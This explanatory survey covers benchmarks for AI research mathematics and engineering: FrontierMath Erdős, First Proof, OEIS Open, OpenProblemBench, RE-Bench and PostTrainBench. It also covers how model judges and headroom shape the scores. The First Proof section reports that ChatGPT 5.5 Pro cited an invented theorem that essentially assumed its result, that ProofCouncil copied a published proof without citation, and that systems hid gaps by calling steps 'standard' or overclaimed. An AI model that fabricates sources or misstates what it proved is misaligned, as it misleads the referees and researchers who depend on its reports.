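All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. At $300 an attempt, the benchmark's 3% success rate implies about $10,000 per solution. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, about three each, and solved none. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a particular conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail all three attempts 30% of the time, so it may be able to solve a few of the 56 with more attempts.

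An accepted proof earns one point, however strong the result. Problem 126 concerns how many different primes divide the sums of pairs taken from n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this number is at least a constant multiple of log n, and Erdős later asked for any faster rate of growth. Astra found three distinct proofs, in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). Each would earn one point, although the strongest went far beyond the question. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and n^(1/2) is 1,000, before allowing for the constants.

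### What Astra proved

Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931, when he was 18. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and their sums are all different and lie between 0 and nN, where N is the largest number in the set, so N must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/n. This limit can be improved because the sums bunch around their average. At least three-quarters of them fall in a band 2N√n wide, so N must be at least a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. Erdős believed that N must be at least a constant times 2ⁿ.

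Astra proved him wrong by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are arbitrarily large sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof constructs a sequence of matrices (grids of numbers) whose determinants shrink towards zero, and turns them into sets with the required property. It doesn't establish how large a set has to be for its largest number to fall below a given fraction of 2ⁿ, although Bloom thinks a little more work could probably fix this.

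The disproof of problem 74 is also a general theorem. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if any n of its points could be made two-colourable by removing very few links. Astra proved that if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with n, three colours are always enough.

Its proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. The conjecture is that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree on k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 3, this means only that a network with more than n/2 links must have two links that share a point.

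Astra's proof lines up the n points in every order and adds up the number of links from the first point in each order. Each link contributes 2(n − 1)! to the total, so m links contribute 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, if the network does not contain the tree, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n! by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any network with more links must contain the tree.

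Mathematicians had missed this argument for more than sixty years, so a problem can stay unsolved for decades and still have a short, simple solution. Even so, Astra found the proof in only one of three attempts. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects experts to need some time to understand it.

### Too much headroom to rank the models

The September run left 97% of the scale above Astra, but it was a poor way to rank the five models. If Astra and a rival were equally good and two solutions fell at random among their 136 attempts, both would go to the same model about half the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.5). Astra would have needed six solutions to the rival's none to bring that probability below one in twenty. The other four models all scored zero, so the benchmark could not rank them against each other.

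Repeated attempts are better evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The other models tried each problem only once, and a model with a 50% chance of solving each would fail both a quarter of the time. Five more attempts at each problem would cost at most $3,000 per model, and such a model would fail all ten about once in a thousand times.

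The conjectures proved more solvable than the September scores suggested. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 had been settled by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from results that OpenAI released on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and attributed to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that the release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

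OpenAI had now reported the number of problems tried, which its August announcement left out, but it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues put the average cost very roughly between $100 and $1,000 per result. Solutions from outside the benchmark do not count towards any model's score. But if a model solved 17 conjectures under the benchmark's own rules, the same exact test would clearly distinguish its score from Astra's score of two.

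### Four objections

Formalising a proof can take a lot of work, which was one reason Epoch AI did not use Lean for the Open Problems. The OpenAI model's written solution to the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep theorem that the argument used and Lean's library lacked. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with complete Lean proofs, so most of them, as published, would have scored zero on this benchmark.

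Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. This makes failures hard to interpret, although it doesn't weaken the evidence from a success. It also complicates comparisons over time, because the same argument will take less work to formalise as the library grows, and a later model could score higher without being better at mathematics.

Another objection is that partial progress earns no credit. If a model proved that one of the conjectures implied a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians would often accept that as a definitive result on the conjecture, but the benchmark would record a failure. Partial credit would help separate models that now all score zero, but somebody would have to decide what each partial result was worth, and the benchmark uses Lean to avoid such judgements.

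Published solutions will also enter the training data of later models. This had not happened by 29 October, because the latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the conjectures solved before the models' training cutoffs and compare all models on the rest.

Removing solved conjectures would prevent memorised proofs from counting, but it would also bring back the floor effect. If Epoch AI dropped all 17 solved conjectures, 51 would remain, and Astra would score zero on them because every conjecture it had solved would be gone. A new model would face only unsolved problems. Epoch AI notes that the full list would still be informative in one respect, since a later model that fails on a problem Astra solved is presumably weaker at mathematics.

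Finally, the list reflects one mathematician's taste, as Bloom admits. It favours number theory and combinatorics, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of numbers has a different sum. Bloom would be surprised if a single insight solved all seven, but such an insight would earn a model seven of the 68 points. This bias matters less for comparing models than for judging their ability across mathematics. The list also does not test the skill of asking good questions. Daniel Litt says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

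### OEIS Open

Easier conjectures are better for ranking current models. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a volunteer-edited database of number sequences. One conjecture was that the remainders left when 1², 2², …, n² are each divided by n never add up to more than (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, below the limit of 12. An AI model proved the conjecture for all n at a cost of $86.

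Tsoukalas and colleagues had assembled the collection by asking Google's Gemini to choose, from 2,649 open conjectures, ones that were interesting and suited to automated proof but not famous. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. By the simple error formula, Opus's lead over Gemini is nearly three standard errors, which is enough to distinguish the two models, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to do so.

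On a random subset of 100 OEIS Open conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. Both scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős a few weeks later. Success rates on OEIS Open rose by around ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no sign of levelling off at $200. Giving models the collection of mathematics papers or a more elaborate harness made no difference.

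Adamczewski first checked Opus's submissions with an older checker, SafeVerify, and then with Comparator, which reduced Opus's total from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected its proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements were defective, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. Adamczewski thinks other statements probably misrepresent the original conjectures, and these are likely to be easier to solve.

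A high score on OEIS Open is weak evidence of ability beyond the best people, because most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. The encyclopedia entries for 47% of the conjectures list no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the collection. Specialists might solve many of the conjectures if they spent a few days trying, but there is no human baseline to show how many.

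## Answers judged by referees and by models: First Proof and unsolved questions

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, and translating one into Lean can take more work than finding it. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead asks specialists to read what AI systems write. Its contributors supply problems that they have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have not published. Each problem is therefore new to the models and known to be solvable, with a human proof of known length.

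### From open experiment to refereed test

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems whose proofs ran to five pages at most, and released their solutions a week later. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally marked the results. OpenAI put its own score at five out of ten, but Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying that it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. According to The Sociable, public models offered proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct. Harvard FAS reported that the organisers found some submitted proofs nearly impossible to check.

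First Proof ran the second batch itself (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without human help. Only systems built on publicly available models could enter, which excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia (Wang, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams.

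The organisers gave each system an animal name to hide its identity. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days in June, and at least two of them read each answer. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. Verdicts of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass. Referees considered a mathematical gap minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the repair. They did not fail a correct proof for being badly written.

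ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich, gave passing answers to six of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness each solved five, and Princeton's solved one. Together they solved seven. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main underlying model, solved that problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" because some answers were close to the pass threshold.

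No mathematician took the test, so Nature had no human score to compare when it concluded that the systems had not lived up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. The contributors would score ten out of ten as a group, but nobody knows how many of the problems one of them could solve in 24 hours.

### An answer that did not match the key

One June problem shows an advantage of referees over an answer key. A prize is split into shares of any sizes, and a player wins each share independently with probability p. For which values of p is the chance of winning at least a fraction p of the prize at least p, however the prize is split?

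Some values of p are easy to rule out. With two equal shares and p = 0.6, the player needs both shares, which has a probability of only 0.36. With three equal shares and p = 0.4, the player needs at least two, which has a probability of 0.352. The same arguments rule out every value between 1/2 and 1 and between 1/3 and 1/2, respectively, but values below 1/3 are harder to rule out.

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proved that the property holds when p is at most 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the question to an almost 40-year-old conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection. It proved the property for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for p = 2/k for every whole number k ≥ 6. Neither result settles every value below 1/3, and neither contains the other. The referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and partly new, and passed its answer.

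The marking scheme still had a ceiling. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. The referees rated the proof essentially flawless, the highest mark available, but a proof that only equalled the human one would have earned the same mark.

### Nine out of ten

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each problem again got a single attempt and the review was again double-blind, this time with separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness marks ran from −1 to 1, an answer needed at least 0.5 to count as correct, and a missing answer scored zero.

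| System | Main models | Correct answers in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Negative marks were meant to discourage wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, answering raises the expected score only when the system is more than 50% likely to be right. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. However, the headline score counts only correct answers, so guessing can't lower it.

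Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, so ProofCouncil's two additional correct answers cost about $926 each. A harness does not always help. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra alone. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

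Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and every answer contained major errors. Reviewers generally considered it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, which suggests that open-weight models lag behind the leading ones by at least six months, compared with the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. But this was a single run, and a different harness might have got more out of the same model.

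First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027, because a single set of ten problems no longer suits both. On the October set, ProofCouncil scored near the maximum and Humanize scored the minimum.

### Borrowed proofs and invented theorems

The systems attributed results poorly in June. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands whose solution he had recently published. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil copied some passages line by line, including the labels, without citing him. On Larry Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the required result from a theorem that it attributed to one of his earlier papers. The paper contained no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement that the model had to prove.

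In June, reviewers found citation problems in six of ProofCouncil's nine answers. The systems cited the literature better by October, but reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's October answers received a negative average mark for it. The citation and exposition marks leave headroom that the correctness score does not, although much of it is below ordinary professional standards.

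Reviewers also have to reconstruct badly explained arguments before they can check them. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often spelled out routine steps in detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes by calling it "standard". One June answer treated a theorem that held almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The whole proof depended on that difference, and a non-expert could easily have missed it.

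### New problems of the same kind

Each new batch replaces problems that models could have memorised, but related work can still be in their training data, as the Möbius problem showed. New batches also don't make the problems harder, because contributors still have to solve them first and fit the proof into a few pages.

First Proof tried to exclude easy problems from its June batch by testing candidates on several models, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. First Proof could not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in this check because the model was not available on the required privacy terms, and it later solved half the set. A similar filter had raised the share of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but for First Proof a specialist had also checked each contributor's proof.

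Human effort turned out to be a poor guide to which June problems would defeat the systems.

| Problem | Contributors' account of the effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Topology of a space built from matchings | About four hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Maps between four-dimensional rectangles | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Randomly disturbed heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
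| Lattices built from trees | Four to five months, including work on a wider conjecture | 2 of 3 that answered |

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the problems nobody solved were not necessarily the hardest. According to Wang, she thought their subjects and proof methods were further from the published literature. If she is right, contributors could make the next batch harder by choosing problems less like published work, without requiring longer proofs.

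*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) offers further evidence that new questions can be easy for models. It presents 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in about six weeks. After five models made one attempt each, 41 questions remained unsolved. Another 20 runs by each of three models reduced that number to 16, and three runs by two more powerful models reduced it to two.

Ten problems are also too few to measure progress precisely. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.3), even if both batches were equally hard. Within a batch, as on the 40-question test, a system must solve at least six more problems than a rival to show that it is better, and it can't do so if the rival has solved more than four. By this standard, there was already no usable headroom left in June.

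### Questions nobody has answered

A test that goes beyond its contributors' knowledge has to use unsolved questions, and some designers have tried using them without verifiers or formal proofs. Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions for UQ from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Automatic rules and AI models screened the candidate questions, and people reviewed those that remained. Models also judge the proposed answers, and answers that pass go to a public site where experts can examine them.

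At launch, the judges accepted the best model's answers to 15% of the questions. Early checks by people found some of those answers correct, but the 15% measures acceptance by the judges rather than correctness. UQ relies on models being better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. As with HorizonMath and OEIS Open, some of the questions may be open only because no specialist has spent time on them.

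*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from research papers instead. An AI system extracted candidate questions from the literature, and the researchers checked whether later papers had solved them. They kept 82 problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, including the Goldbach conjecture of 1742 and a question from a 2025 paper. Seven models each had up to 12 hours per problem, without internet access.

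One physics problem generalises Linus Pauling's estimate of the number of ways to arrange the hydrogen atoms in ice. It concerns a network in which every point has d links and each link has a direction, with as many links leading into each point as out of it. If the directions were random, a point would meet this condition with probability C(d, d/2)/2ᵈ, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of its links. Pauling's method treats the points as independent, which gives about (C(d, d/2)/2^(d/2))ⁿ arrangements for n points, or 1.5ⁿ when each point has four links.

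The open question was whether the error in this estimate, measured per point on a logarithmic scale, vanishes as d grows, however large the network is. Several models proved special cases or produced useful reformulations. GPT-6 Astra gave a general argument that the error shrinks at least as fast as (log d/d)^(1/3), up to a constant. All four judges accepted the argument.

### Four judges and no referee

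The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Each judge read every answer separately, without a reference solution, and classified it as solved, partly solved or unsolved. The judges also graded partial results as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved.

| Solver | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
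|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Astra's average was 14%, and no other model averaged more than about 7%. All four judges agreed on eight of Astra's solutions. Li and colleagues report no expert confirmation of any of them, so the 14%, like UQ's 15%, is not an expert-confirmed success rate.

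The judges agreed that Astra came first but disagreed about the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of both OpenAI models and the harshest of the other five. It accepted only eight solutions from those five models combined, while each of the other judges accepted between 22 and 26. It may favour reasoning that resembles its own, or it may be a better judge, able to find errors the others miss and follow Astra's harder arguments. Only experts who read the disputed answers could tell which explanation is right.

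Partial credit helps separate models that rarely solve a problem fully. If nontrivial partial results and breakthroughs count as well as full solutions, Astra averages 84%, Kimi K3 74%, GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and GLM-5.3 63%. This avoids the floor effect seen on FrontierMath Erdős, where four of the five models scored zero, but it makes the scores depend even more on the judges' opinions.

Those opinions varied widely. The judges also recorded whether an answer claimed more than it had established. Of GLM-5.3-Flash's 82 answers, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 30% overclaimed, and GLM-5.3 judged that 93% did.

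### How far to trust a judge

Judges can sometimes grade a solution to a problem they could not solve themselves. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is short enough for many mathematicians to follow, although none had found it in more than sixty years. A long argument with one hidden false step is much harder to judge.

A judge's mistakes matter more when scores are low. Suppose a model solves one of 82 problems, and a judge accepts that solution along with 5% of the wrong answers, or about four of the other 81. The model then scores five out of 82, or 6%. Most of the judges gave Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max about that score. A judge that is right 95% of the time could therefore produce those results even if most of the solutions it accepted were wrong.

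First Proof gives some reason to suspect this. Model judges credited Kimi K3 with solving between three and seven open problems, while human referees found major errors in all ten answers from Humanize, which also runs on Kimi K3. The harnesses and questions differed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. If each of four judges had a 20% chance of accepting a wrong proof and their errors were independent, all four would accept it less than 0.2% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, that figure would be 20%. Kimi K3 made this kind of mistake as a solver when it checked one program against another that used the same wrong convention, and the two agreed. Li and colleagues warn that agreement between their judges does not reveal the error rate, and recommend that experts check a sample of accepted, disputed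 and rejected answers.

Judges also need a standard for how much a proof may leave out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives model judges two sets of instructions. The stricter set, modelled on mathematical olympiads, treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial fault. The other, written for First Proof answers, treats the same gap as minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it. First Proof's referees were stricter than this second set. In June they failed a ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answer that had a coherent strategy but left its central lemmas unproved.

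Tests of model judges on other material have produced mixed results. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors in policy evaluation papers that AI models found. For the best models, this share rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. However, finding recognised types of error in empirical papers is a different task from deciding whether a new mathematical argument works.

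Judging quality is harder still. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) gave models two versions of each of 218 entries for Lean's mathematics library, one that human reviewers had sent back and one they later accepted. The best model preferred the accepted version 80.8% of the time and the worst 63.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

Expert referees are the obvious check on such judges, but there are too few of them. "Grading an AI-generated solution is kind of a painful, thankless task," Williams told Howlett. In June, thirty people spent two days on 39 answers, which is about a day and a half of specialist time per answer. About 216 of the results in OpenAI's October release lacked complete Lean proofs. At First Proof's rate, refereeing them would take about 330 working days of specialist time, and more if the proofs exceed First Proof's page limit. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October,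 four days after the release, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

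## Research engineering tasks scored without an upper limit: RE-Bench and its successors

First Proof needed about a day and a half of specialist time to judge the argument in each answer. Many engineering problems can be scored without a judge. If the task is to make a program faster, a computer can time the result, and the measurement still works when the program is faster than anything people have written. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, applied this principle in RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues presented in 2024.

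RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering tasks. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, with METR's Neev Parikh, sorts them into three kinds: shortening a program's running time, reducing a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) and raising a model's win rate. In one task, the test-taker speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). In another, they diagnose and repair a corrupted model.

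METR also had 61 experts make 71 attempts, each lasting eight hours. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, METR designed the tasks so that most experts could make some progress in that time. This design protects the test against a floor effect, at least for people.

### The normalised score

Seconds, losses and win rates can't be averaged directly, so RE-Bench converts each result to a common scale:

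score = (result − starting point) / (reference − starting point)

Every test-taker starts with the same working but unimpressive solution, and the reference is a strong solution that METR obtained from human experts. A result equal to the starting solution's scores 0, one equal to the reference's scores 1, and a better one scores above 1.

One RE-Bench task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does. Suppose the original script takes 400 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. RE-Bench scores its speed tasks on the logarithm of the running time, so cutting the time from 400 seconds to 200 would raise the score as much as cutting it from 200 to 100. If the score were based on seconds saved, the first cut would count twice as much as the second.

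| Running time | Score if calculated from seconds | Score if calculated from the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 400 seconds (starting point) | 0 | 0 |
| 200 seconds | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100 seconds (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 50 seconds | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 25 seconds | 1.25 | 2 |

If the score were linear in seconds, even a script that finished instantly would score only 400/300, or 1.33. That ceiling is not far above the human reference, and large speedups near it would barely change the score. With a logarithmic score, every halving of the time adds half a point, and the formula has no maximum, although the hardware limits how fast the script can run.

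The win-rate tasks do have a ceiling, because nobody can win more than 100% of the time. If the starting model won 10% of comparisons and the reference won 60%, the highest possible score would be 90/50, or 1.8, still well above the reference's score of 1.

### From 2024 to 2026

Of the 71 expert attempts, 17 (about 24%) matched or beat the reference solution. A score of 1 is therefore a good result for an expert with one working day, but an expert with a month would presumably score higher.

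Wijk and colleagues compared human experts and AI agents at several total time budgets, which could be split across separate attempts with only the best one counted. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. An expert may need much of the first two hours to understand the code, whereas an agent can write and test a solution within minutes, but the agents of 2024 gained less from extra time than the experts did.

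That comparison is now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass rates from METR's run logs for a larger suite that reuses the RE-Bench tasks. GPT-4o passed none of its runs, and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024, passed 9.2%. GPT-5 passed 38.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, passed 97.4%, which is what 38 passes in 39 runs would give.

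To calculate a pass rate, METR had to set a pass mark on each open-ended scale. If the mark were 0.8, runs that scored 0.81 and 3 would both count as passes, and a run that scored 0.79 would count the same as one that achieved nothing. With pass/fail scoring, a successor to Opus 4.6 could improve on only one run in 39, which is too few to show that it is better at engineering. On the original scale, it could still show this by producing faster programs or lower losses.

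Pass rates are easy to combine with results from pass-or-fail tasks, and they keep one enormous speedup from dominating the average. But METR built RE-Bench so that scores could go above the human reference, and converting them to pass rates removes that part of the scale.

### Fifty-two times faster, and saturated

Anthropic has run a private set of AI research tasks on its models and reported the results in system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a new model. In one task, the model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times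 in April 2026.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview compares open-ended task scores with estimates of how long a person would need to reach certain results.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human reference points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a GPU kernel (best run) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours |
| Speeding up model training (average) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× in 4 to 8 hours |
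| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (best score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% in 40 hours |

Mythos Preview had the best score in every row, so the suite's scores still distinguished it from its predecessors. Anthropic nevertheless called the suite saturated, although it did not meet Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation.

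Anthropic used the suite differently, to check whether a model might be able to speed up AI research dramatically. It treated success on these tasks as a likely precondition for that ability, so it could rule the danger out if a model failed. A pass meant only that Anthropic could no longer rule the danger out this way. Although the scores had no upper limit, a speedup of 50 times led to the same conclusion as a speedup of 10 times.

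Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of these tasks, but its own table shows that the model passed 77.2% of the compiler tests, below the 40-hour threshold of 90%. The model cleared the other two 40-hour thresholds and every 4-hour and 8-hour threshold. Anthropic evidently did not consider one missed threshold enough to support a safety judgement, and it turned to other evidence, including a staff survey.

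On a scale with no upper limit, scores can rise far beyond the range in which human performance has been measured. Anthropic could have made the suite useful again by adding higher reference points, but somebody would have had to measure how far a person gets in 400 hours, which is ten weeks of full-time work on a single task.

Anthropic also stopped reporting the tasks scored from 0 to 1, because they had saturated and no longer distinguished between recent models.

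### How large is a large speedup?

The kernel task shows why a speedup multiple is hard to interpret without human reference points. Anthropic estimates that a person would make the kernel 4 times faster after one hour of work, 200 times faster after eight hours, and 300 times faster after 40. The rise from 200 to 300 is about half the size of the rise from 4 to 200, but it takes more than four times as long. Nobody has published a similar estimate for making the training code 52 times faster, so that figure can't be converted into human time.

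Multiples also depend on how bad the starting program is. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* describes a kernel used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Expert kernel engineers had set it as a challenge, so the best human versions were already highly optimised. The AI method TTT-Discover produced a version more than 15% better than any of them. The engineers judged the result legitimate and said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed. That 15% gain is more direct evidence of performance above the best people than a 52-fold gain over code that nobody had tried hard to optimise.

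Scores also depend on the harness. Opus 4.6 made Anthropic's kernel 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. The second result exceeds the 399-fold speedup in the table for Mythos Preview, a newer model.

Anthropic has used a similar formula on a more open-ended problem, getting a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matches the weak model's own performance, and 100% matches the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000. Because 100% represents an ideal rather than a human solution, the scale had 77 points of headroom above the two researchers, and the agents used 74 of them on the first published attempt. The method they found did not transfer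 cleanly to full-sized models.

### PostTrainBench

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text to produce a base model, then turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training. An agent receives a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one high-end GPU, but no training data or starter code. Four base models and seven target tests make 28 combinations.

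The human reference is the official version of each model, which its developer's experts post-trained. The base models averaged 7.5% and the official versions averaged 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%.

The average weights each test by 1/(official score − base score), which makes it another form of RE-Bench's normalised score. An agent's gain over the base models, divided by the official versions' gain, is (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%. Averaging the agent's normalised scores on the seven tests gives the same result.

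| Target test | Base models | Opus 4.6 | Official versions | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| HealthBench, easy version (health advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
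| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

On GPQA, the base models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they often failed to give an answer in the required format. Opus 4.6 covered 61% of the gap by raising them only to the level of guessing. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach an average of about 30% fairly easily, mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions. They also found that the base models averaged 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

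Agents sometimes beat the official versions of models. On BFCL, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one of Google's small models to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and the agent had to prepare the model for only one test. Beating the official score therefore shows that an agent can specialise a model well, which is easier than matching all of Google's work.

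PostTrainBench has a ceiling because scores on its seven tests can't exceed 100%. Perfect scores on all seven would give about 2.1 on the normalised scale. The practical ceiling is unknown but surely lower, because models this small could hardly answer every GPQA question.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November 2026 for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. Sol covered 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. These results average over only one base model, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

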